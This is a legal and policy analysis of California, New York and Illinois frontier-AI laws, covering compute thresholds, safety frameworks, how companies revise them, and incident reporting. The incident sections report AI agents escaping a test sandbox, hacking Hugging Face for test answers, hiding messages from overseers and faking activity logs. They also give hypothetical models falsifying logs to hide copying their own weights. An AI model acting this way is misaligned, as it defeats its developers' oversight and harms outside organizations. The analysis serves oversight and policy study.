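### Which models and companies are over the line

Outside estimates give only a minimum number of models. CSIS, using Epoch AI's data from May 2026, counted three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 operations and listed Grok 4 as the largest training run known in mid-2026, at about 5 × 10^26.

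The other cases are less clear. An Epoch AI list of models up to mid-2025 estimates GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which would put it below the threshold, but labels the estimate low-precision. The same list puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but calls the figure speculative, with a likely range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The developers know the real totals, but outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is above the threshold.

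CSIS concluded from its count that only xAI and OpenAI would meet both tests. The true number is almost certainly higher, because the count omits models whose developers disclose too little to estimate their compute. If the fivefold yearly growth continued after Grok 4, the largest training runs of late 2026 used more than 10^27 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030. By then the threshold would cover many models no longer near the frontier.

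Grok 3 passed California's threshold in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. Brookings, a Washington think tank, erred in the other direction when it said that no current model met the threshold because it was "several orders of magnitude" above existing training runs. Its estimate that the law covers five to eight companies is more plausible. Brookings named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also treats five companies as the largest frontier developers, but has SpaceXAI, which now develops the Grok models, in place of Microsoft.

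| Company | Evidence on computation | Revenue above $500 million | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Grok 3 and Grok 4 well above the line | Yes, with affiliates | Large frontier developer |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 near or above the line; among the five largest developers | Yes | Large frontier developer |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 probably above the line; among the five largest | Yes | Large frontier developer |
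| Google | No firm estimate above the line; among the five largest | Yes | Almost certainly a large frontier developer |
| Meta | A 2025 model at about half the line; among the five largest | Yes | Very likely a large frontier developer |
| Microsoft | No estimate above the line; on Brookings' list | Yes | Uncertain |

Epoch AI also named Nvidia and the Chinese company ByteDance among the developers with enough hardware for large-scale training. Both have enough revenue that a single large training run would bring either under the full set of duties. It will be easier to tell which companies are covered from 2027, when New York and Illinois begin publishing lists of the large frontier developers that have registered.

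The European Union (EU) sets its threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the developer must then evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Basic duties on documentation and copyright begin at 10^23. By CSIS's count, about eighteen models were above the EU's 10^25 threshold in May 2026, compared with three above the American one. The model in the worked example would have passed the 10^25 threshold before any reinforcement learning. The European AI Office can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, which no agency can do under the three state laws.

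### Cases at the edges

The most important gap in the revenue test is that it misses well-funded laboratories with little revenue. If chips that perform 10^15 operations a second rented for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $56 million, which investors in a promising start-up could easily cover. The laboratory would be a frontier developer, but it would not need a safety framework or have to send the state summaries of risks from internal use. It could keep a very capable model in-house for years without meeting either requirement.

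California's legislature seems to have wanted a different result. It said in its instructions for the yearly review of the definitions that "large frontier developer" should apply to "well-resourced frontier developers." A company with billions in venture capital is well-resourced by any ordinary standard, so revenue is a poor measure of what the legislature had in mind. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, includes "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the design choices California faces.

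Foreign developers have no exemption. If a Chinese company with more than $500 million in revenue trains a model above the threshold and posts the weights online for free, that counts as deployment under all three laws, because the company has made the model available for others to use, modify or copy. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State," so a copy running on a server in Buffalo seems to be enough. The Illinois General Assembly used similar words for the duty to register. California's act has no provision on territory, so its reach depends on general rules about when a state may regulate a company based elsewhere.

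Winning a case against such a company would be much harder than showing that the law applies. A developer with no staff or assets in the United States could ignore both the lawsuit and the fine. By then, the model's weights would also be on thousands of computers. The laws would have more effect on a foreign company that also sells services to Americans.

A company that fine-tunes another company's model will usually fall outside the laws, though this is less clear in Illinois. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^24 of its own. The result is still a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But in California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the start-up has used only a hundredth of the threshold amount. The Illinois definition lacks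 this wording, so it could conceivably cover the start-up for training a model whose total meets the threshold, although the legislature probably didn't intend that.

Under the California and New York wording, if two companies share the work on a model, it could exceed the threshold without having a developer with duties under either law. In the worked example, this would happen if one company did the first 4.8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company did the remaining 6 × 10^25. The finished model would be above the threshold at 1.08 × 10^26, but neither company would have used enough computation to be a frontier developer.

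The laws count affiliates together for revenue but don't mention them in the compute test, so a company might try to avoid coverage by dividing a training run between two subsidiaries. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group "acting in concert," which should prevent this. California's act has no such definition, but it directs courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, and a judge would probably reject such an obvious split.

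Of the three states, only New York has an explicit exemption for universities. It covers academic research on AI models by accredited colleges and universities in the state, and by Empire AI, a research computing consortium. It doesn't cover commercial work or universities elsewhere. Illinois, like New York, refers to nongovernmental organizations in its definition of a "person", so its law may cover Northwestern, a private university, but not the University of Illinois, a public one. The difference is theoretical for now because most universities can't afford a training run of 10^26 operations. If a major private university did train such a model, its tuition, grants and hospital income could bring its revenue above $500 million, and it would then have the same duties as OpenAI.

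## Safety frameworks and transparency reports

Most of what the public learns under the three laws will come from developers' safety frameworks and transparency reports, because the incident reports and risk summaries that developers send to state agencies are exempt from public records laws.

### The ten topics

The California Legislature listed ten topics that a framework must cover, and New York and Illinois copied the list almost word for word. The topics fall into four groups:

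- Measuring danger: the capability thresholds the developer uses and how it tests models against them, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards.
- Acting on the results: the safeguards it applies, how it reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around its overseers.
- Security and emergencies: how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.
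- Upkeep: how it incorporates outside standards and best practices, when it updates the framework, and which internal governance practices ensure that staff follow it.

Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous once it can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen. The framework would have to describe this threshold and how the developer tests for it, perhaps by comparing students who have the model's help with students who don't. It would also describe what the developer does if a model crosses the threshold, such as adding a filter that blocks questions about pathogens and having a senior official confirm that the filter works before release.

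The list is more prescriptive about governance and safeguards than the "safety and security protocol" in New York's original bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. But it only requires developers to address each topic, and doesn't require any particular practice. For example, a developer must describe how it "approaches" using third parties, and might try to satisfy this by writing that it consults outsiders when it sees a need. The statutory definition calls for "protocols," so a document containing only generalities could fail, though it is unclear how specific the document must be.

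### Thresholds that developers set themselves

Capability thresholds matter more than the other topics because the safeguards depend on them. If a developer sets a threshold so high that none of its models reaches it, the framework may never call for stronger safeguards. Developers set their own thresholds and also choose how many tiers to have.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes three risk tiers in Meta's 2025 policy. Meta would release a model with "moderate" risk, withhold one with "high" risk, and stop developing one with "critical" risk. Meta has since changed the rule for "high" risk. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how twelve developers have revised their frameworks, reproduces the old and new wording of this rule and several others.

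| Developer | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (December 2025, revised June 2026) | Release requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK | xAI judges whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin of security |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025, revised September 2025) | A model can make AI progress substantially faster, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate, or has already done so | A model has already made AI progress substantially faster than "historical rates" |
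| Anthropic (May 2025, revised February 2026) | Full reassessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (computation adjusted for better methods) or six months of improvements | A risk report every three to six months |
| Meta (February 2025, revised April 2026) | No release of a model that gives significant help toward a catastrophic outcome | Release allowed if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |

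The xAI threshold comes from a framework the company wrote for SB 53. The other three come from policies that developers first published voluntarily, but they show the kind of wording the laws accept.

MASK tests whether a model will lie when it has a reason to, which matters because a dishonest model is harder to supervise. xAI's threshold was lenient, since a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would have passed, but it was a number that anyone able to run the test could have checked. xAI's revised text gives outsiders much less to check. Google DeepMind's revision also removed a number, along with the word "can." Read literally, its threshold now applies only after a model has sped up AI research, when a warning would be less useful.

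According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), company frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. One reason is that nobody yet knows how to turn a test score into a probability of disaster. This makes it hard for a legislature to set the thresholds itself, and equally hard for an outsider to say that a company's thresholds are wrong.

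### How "comply with" creates a legal duty

All three laws require a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Without the words "comply with," a developer could publish a framework and then ignore it, as long as it made no false statements about what it was doing. The New York State Senate's text also lists a developer's failure to "comply with its own frontier AI framework" among the grounds for a fine.

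How much the duty requires depends on how the company words its commitments. If a company writes "We will not release a model that crosses this threshold," releasing one is a clear violation. "We aim not to release" such a model is harder to enforce, and "we may consider delaying release" is almost impossible to violate. The laws also cap the fine for each violation, but it is unclear how to count violations. Stelling, Murray, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) noted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California's law does not specify what counts as a violation. If a company skips a promised test on three models, the state could presumably claim one violation or three.

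xAI's framework shows how a revision can change a company's legal exposure. xAI (2025) stated in its December 30 framework that the document complied with SB 53, which took effect two days later. For the next six months, if xAI had released a model with a dishonesty rate above the limit, the Attorney General could have shown a breach with a single test result. Under the June text, the state would have to argue that xAI had misjudged which risks were acceptable. The change may have had nothing to do with avoiding lawsuits, since xAI (2026) modeled the new version on the European Union's code of practice, but the effect is the same.

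Some commitments also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, a voluntary safety policy, lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's policy lets it consider how much risk a model adds beyond the risk competitors' models already pose. A company with such a clause in its legally required framework could lower its safeguards without violating the framework.

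### Differences between the three texts

New York requires detail on how a developer "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require only an account of how the developer "approaches" it. New York and California cover the same topics, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls their framework requirements identical, but New York's wording gives the state a better argument against a framework that only sets out principles. A company is unlikely to write a separate framework for each state, so New York's standard could also shape the frameworks that Californians read.

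California has not settled how detailed safety frameworks should be. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, listed this among the choices the state still faced in carrying out SB 53.

The Illinois General Assembly added a requirement that large developers provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in machine-readable form, "to facilitate verification of model claims." A researcher could then use software to compare the summaries for dozens of models instead of searching through long PDF files. However, the rule does not make the summaries more informative, and it does not apply to the frameworks.

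Illinois requires transparency reports a year before frameworks, so a large developer's reports in 2027 must summarize assessments made under a framework that the state does not yet require. This should cause little trouble, because California already requires the same companies to have one.

### What goes into a transparency report

A transparency report is due before or at the moment of release, for a substantially modified model as well as a new one. A smaller developer's report contains only the basic facts described earlier. A large developer must add summaries of four things:

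- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- any other steps it took to follow its framework for this model.

The statutes set no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries. They require no tests beyond those the framework calls for, so a weak framework leads to a report with little information.

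The developer has some say over when a report is due, because its framework must explain how it decides that a modification is substantial. Companies update their models often, sometimes without changing the name. If a developer defines "substantially modified" narrowly, it can make a series of small improvements that add up to a large one without publishing a new report. Smaller developers have no framework, and the laws don't otherwise define the term for them.

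A developer can meet the requirement with a system card or model card, the document that AI companies already publish alongside a new model. Anthropic says its system cards cover a model's capabilities, limitations, training, safety evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). A company that already publishes such cards may therefore need to add only a few paragraphs. The main effect of the law is that the company can no longer release a model weeks before publishing its card, or without publishing one at all.

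Developers may redact both frameworks and transparency reports where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Some redaction is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model failed a weapons test could help someone build the weapon. The trade secrets exception is broader and could cover the test methods that outside experts would most want to see. In Illinois, the independent auditor will still have access to the unredacted versions.

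The ban on materially false or misleading statements covers more than the documents the law requires, so it could apply to a blog post or an executive's claim in an interview. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. An executive's sincere claim that a model was safe would probably not be exempt if the executive had ignored the company's own test results.

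### Legal frameworks and voluntary policies

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two documents, one for California's SB 53 and one for their broader safety policy. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its SB 53 document, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy." OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. The framework states that it "is our Frontier AI Framework" under the law, and OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

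Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage by the AI or loss of control over it. It sorts models into tiers within each category, and the second tier for sabotage and loss of control concerns a model's ability to automate AI research. The framework commits Anthropic to publishing a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. According to that changelog, which Zhu reproduces, the company revised the tiers in March 2026, the thresholds for automated research and for new chemical and biological weapons in June, and the automated research threshold again in July.

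A separate legal document is convenient for companies that must satisfy several governments, and OpenAI's also serves as a public summary for the European Union. But it also lets a company keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy that the state may be unable to enforce. The Attorney General could argue that the voluntary policy is part of the company's legal framework, since the definition covers any "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. The company would answer that the law requires one published framework and that it has identified that document. The company probably has the better argument, though it must still avoid misleading the public about its voluntary policy.

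### Anthropic's pause commitment

The main objection to the framework requirement is that a company can write a weak framework or weaken a strong one later. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Governor Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough." The best-known example of a company loosening its own rules is Anthropic, which did so less than two months after the law took effect.

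Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments to add stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability. The policy in force until February 2026 also said that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed the stricter security standard, and Anthropic had not yet met that standard, the company "will pause training" until it had.

Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay development and release as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model. The promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead," and rivals in this industry are usually close behind.

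Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
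- The political climate had turned against regulation, so the government action that Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would prompt was slow to arrive.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible."

The first reason should worry legislators, because the state laws rely on the same kind of threshold. If Anthropic's own scientists cannot tell whether a model has crossed one, a court will find it even harder. The other two reasons explain the drawbacks of a unilateral pause, but they don't show that it would be pointless. Critics can fairly reply that a commitment to pause matters most when it is hard to keep.

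The new version also added requirements that Anthropic publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, with outside review in certain circumstances, and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as public but nonbinding. Zhu counted 26 new commitments and material changes to 60 existing ones. Of those changes, 56 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

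SB 53 probably had no bearing on the change, because Anthropic made it in the voluntary policy. In December the company had praised the law for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable." When Anthropic abandoned the pause, it published its reasons the same day, though the law probably didn't require it to. An earlier retreat attracted less notice. The first version of the policy, in 2023, included a general commitment to pause whenever the company's models outran its safety procedures. Anthropic replaced this in October 2024 with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk," and Zhu found no mention of the change in the company's account of that revision.

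### Does the 30-day rule prevent quiet weakening?

Supporters of the laws can reply that a developer cannot secretly weaken the safety framework the law requires, because it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Employees, journalists, investors and legislators can then object, and a company may decide against a change to avoid the criticism. A ban on weakening frameworks would also lead companies to promise less from the start, because they could never take a promise back.

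The rule does not require anyone's approval or say what counts as a good justification. It may also let a developer, for example, revise its framework on May 1, release a model on May 2 that the old version would have barred, and publish the revision on May 31. The transparency report due with the model might reveal the change, but only if its summary were detailed enough. The law also does not require companies to keep old versions online. Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions of its compliance framework by the time Zhu collected the documents, so readers could not check the company's description of its changes.

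No study appears to have scored the frameworks against the ten topics in SB 53. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on 65 criteria of their own before the law took effect. Zhu's study is more useful here because it measures how openly companies revise their frameworks. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions, commitment by commitment, and counted a change as material if it altered one of six things, such as a commitment's scope, strength or consequence. Eight of the revisions came with some explanation from the company. For these, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the explanation would have learned of each change.

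| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 230 of 306 (75%) |
| Material changes that the company's account did not clearly identify | 252 of 392 (64%) |
| Material changes that the account did not point to at all | 118 of 392 (30%) |
| Weakened, removed or relocated commitments not clearly identified | 130 of 187 (70%) |
| Strengthened commitments not clearly identified | 28 of 54 (52%) |

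Companies were therefore less open about loosening their commitments than about tightening them, although Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything. The numbers are approximate. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did the later reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. When Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, the 64 percent figure fell only slightly, from 67, but the 30 percent figure fell from 53.

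Companies did not clearly identify 60 percent of the changes in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made a difference, and some of the documents, including Anthropic's, were voluntary policies that the 30-day rule may not cover. The rule appears to cover xAI's June 2026 revision. Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other account of that revision from the company, so it is unclear whether xAI published the justification the law requires.

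The law may even have led Microsoft to loosen one commitment. The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations." Both SB 53 and the European code call for a yearly review.

Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every material change and its direction, because a company can justify revising its framework without specifying what it revised. The European code comes closer by requiring a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, but a company can still satisfy that with a general description. Companies could easily meet Zhu's standard by publishing a marked-up copy of the old text. Anthropic already does this for most revisions of its voluntary policy, but did not for version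 3.0, which removed the pause.

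## Reporting incidents and the risks of internal use

Incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use go to the states in confidence, while safety frameworks and transparency reports are public. The incident rules had their first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) broke out of an evaluation at OpenAI and hacked another company, Hugging Face. California officials concluded that the state's law did not require a report.

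### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The three laws define a critical safety incident in the same words. The term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
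- A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out the behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk."

A theft of weights or a loss of control is reportable if it causes a single injury, even a minor one. Property damage doesn't count for either, however large. The most natural reading is that a catastrophic risk "materializes" when it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which are the thresholds in the definition of that term. A lawyer could argue that a smaller disaster also qualifies if it nearly became a catastrophe, but that reading would make the injury requirements for theft and loss of control almost pointless.

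Deception is the only kind of incident a developer must report before any harm occurs. The laws don't define "deceptive techniques" or "loss of control."

The California Legislature used a slightly wider definition in the whistleblower chapter of the same act, where a theft of weights also counts if it damages property. That definition only helps determine which employees are protected, so it doesn't add to what a developer must report.

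### Applying the definition

| Event | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spies copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Theft counts only if it results in death or injury |
| The spies later use their copy in an attack that injures one person | Yes | One injury is enough |
| A model acting alone carries out a cyberattack that causes $200 million in damage | No | The damage is below $1 billion and nobody is hurt |
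| The same attack disables a hospital's equipment and injures a patient | Probably | It is a loss of control causing injury, if the model had escaped its developer's or user's control |
| A model at work inside the company falsifies its activity logs to hide an attempt to copy its own weights | Probably | It deceives the developer's monitoring, and escape is one of the dangers in the definition of catastrophic risk |
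| The model does the same in a test designed to tempt it into falsifying logs | No | The definition excludes such tests |
| A model falsely tells an engineer that its code works | Probably not | The lie does little to increase catastrophic risk |

The reporting rule is hardest to defend for stolen weights, because the duty to report begins only after someone is hurt. The developer cannot switch off a stolen copy, and early warning would give the authorities their best chance of finding it. The developer may also never learn that its stolen model caused the harm.

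The exclusion for tests makes more sense. Developers try to provoke deception so they can find and fix it. If they had to report every instance they provoked, they would have a reason to test less. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior," so a model's deception of its developer during a test of something else could still be a reportable incident.

It can be hard to say what a test was designed to elicit. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an experiment in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then also reached the wider internet. The test was designed to elicit the escape but arguably not the wider internet access. Even if the test was not designed to elicit that, Anthropic would have had to report the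 event only if the model had also deceived the company in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk.

### Deadlines

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it has | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
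| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The starting point can matter as much as the length of the deadline. Suppose a developer's software detects gaps in a model's activity logs on March 1, 2027. By 9 a.m. on March 4, engineers have good evidence that the model deleted entries to hide a dangerous action, and on March 10 an internal review confirms it. In New York and Illinois, the report is due by 9 a.m. on March 7, before the review ends. California's act doesn't define "discovering," so the report there could be due on March 19, counting from the engineers' evidence, or on March 25, counting from the review's confirmation.

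California's wording gives a company some reason to delay deciding whether an incident has occurred. The "reasonable belief" standard weakens that incentive because the reporting period starts when the company has the facts, even if it has not formally decided what they mean. The standard does less to address a company that fails to look for incidents. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, but the laws set no minimum standard for monitoring.

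The 24-hour report goes to an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police or a public safety agency. Read literally, the rule has a gap because it covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. If a developer learned that thieves were about to use its stolen model to attack people, the theft would not yet qualify because nobody had been hurt. Most companies would surely call the police anyway, and a court might read the rule more broadly.

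### What happens to a report

California has one online portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. Developers and members of the public can file there in confidence, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page from the state's Office of Emergency Services. The reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A few sentences could meet these requirements. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

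In all three states, the agency must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. The reporting sections of the laws don't require the agency to investigate, and they don't give it the power to demand documents or interview engineers.

In California and Illinois, officials may then send an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after "strongly" considering risks such as the exposure of trade secrets. Under the New York State Senate's text, the office may send reports to any other government body and must consider informing the Attorney General. All three laws let a developer instead follow a federal reporting rule that the state has accepted as equivalent.

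The incident reporting rules don't require anyone to tell the public or the victims. If a model breaks into a company's servers, the model's developer can comply with the rules without contacting that company. KQED contrasts this with California's data breach rules, which require a hacked company to disclose the breach.

The legislature and governor in each state will receive a yearly summary of the incidents the agency has reviewed, with the details anonymized and combined. California's summaries begin in January 2027 and New York's in January 2028, while Illinois's first is due by January 1, 2029. The New York and Illinois summaries must also include any changes to the law that the agency recommends.

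These summaries may contain very little. The laws cover only a handful of large developers, so an agency with two incidents to report might be unable to give useful details without revealing whose models were involved. A summary with no incidents could mean that nothing serious had happened, that serious events had fallen outside the definition, or that companies had failed to report them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told an August 2026 hearing that it was unclear whether "anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

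### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a public platform for sharing AI models and data. On July 16, 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack had come from its own agents, which were running on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more powerful, unreleased model. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. It had turned off some of their usual safeguards and placed them in an environment that should have had no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test answers, apparently without any human telling them to.

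According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own test. The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The event could therefore be a critical safety incident only if it met every part of the definition of deception. Arnold and Llerena considered these parts in July:

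- **Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen answers, but it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide this. They might simply have used every available means to complete the task.
- **Outside a test designed to elicit the behavior.** This was arguably true, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled setting and hadn't expected an attack on a real company.
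- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest part to satisfy, since the incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and was a long way from a mass disaster.

A deception can be reportable under the law without causing any harm, and the law's exclusion for tests doesn't cover everything that happens during a test. KQED oversimplified both points when it reported that the law applies only to deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

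At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organizations that OpenAI had given limited access, reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the messages and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

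Falsifying logs is deception aimed at monitoring under almost any definition, which removes most of the July doubt about the first part. The argument about catastrophic risk is also stronger. The law requires only that the model's behavior demonstrate a materially increased risk, not that the harm occur. Hundreds of agents hid their activity from their developer while attacking an outside company. The definition of catastrophic risk includes both autonomous cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control. OpenAI could reply that the attack was no evidence that the model could cause a billion dollars in damage, and the statute doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. The state's answer was reasonable on August 10, but later evidence makes it doubtful.

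It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report with the Office of Emergency Services anyway. KQED reported that OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it is unclear whether these included the office. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

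Even the independent report left out much of what a regulator would want to know. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but it limited the researchers to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

The Hugging Face attack was one of many such events. According to the California complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. The office said the company had publicly disclosed only 27 (Radar Digital, *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organizations affected (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging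 Face and other incidents*, 2026). It also said that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed cases in which their own systems gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers.

If none of the 80 losses of control injured anyone, California's law would not have required a report of any of them unless another ground for reporting applied. The state learned the number from an investigation by its Attorney General.

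### OpenAI's September pause

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model reached the live internet during a training run and used a public chatbot service. It should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped the run and later suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on October 1.

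The announcement came within hours of another disclosure. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, links the pause to several incidents from the summer in which OpenAI agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. OpenAI's incident report attributes the pause to the separate event on September 20, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI warned the federal agencies involved in the website incidents. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told California about the September 20 event.

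The law probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. No injuries were reported, and the published account describes a weakness in OpenAI's network restrictions rather than an attempt by the model to deceive anyone. The test exclusion would not have applied because this was a training run, but that would matter only if the model had deceived someone. The model also may not yet have been a frontier model, if its training had not passed 10^26 operations by September 20.

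Even so, the event undermined the company's argument that its training was safe. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," OpenAI wrote. It had also assumed that its monitoring would detect any successful attempt. It would have been useful for a state agency to know about a failure that led a company to stop its most advanced work, particularly if other developers relied on similar assumptions. But the definition of a critical safety incident leaves out safeguard failures that cause no injury, catastrophe or deception.

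### Summaries of risks from internal use

The states might still learn about such a failure from the summaries that large frontier developers must send them. These summaries cover "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of the developers' frontier models, and are normally due every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the state in writing. In New York, the office must agree to a different schedule, and the Illinois text also appears to require the agency's agreement.

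Unreleased models matter because they are often a company's most capable ones. A developer's own staff are usually the first to use a new model, and they may run it with fewer safeguards than customers would have. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research. A government that saw only released models would then have outdated information. A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it makes a model available to outsiders, so if a company used a powerful model internally for a year, the summaries would be the only regular information the state received about the model's risks.

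A large developer must summarize any assessment it makes of the risks from internal use, but the laws set no minimum standard for these assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule rewards companies for assessing risks less thoroughly or not at all. The framework requirement limits this problem, because a developer must also describe how it assesses these risks and then do what it has described. But a company that promises only a brief yearly assessment would have little to summarize in the other three quarters.

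What counts as internal use is also unclear. An engineer who asks an unreleased model to write code is plainly using it. Training and testing are less certain, because the definition of catastrophic risk lists a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model as separate activities. A company could argue that training and testing are development, so neither the Hugging Face attack nor the September event arose from internal use. The state could answer that the framework section counts a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" among the risks of internal use, which describes both events well. The state's reading fits the purpose of the laws better, but a short definition would have settled the question.

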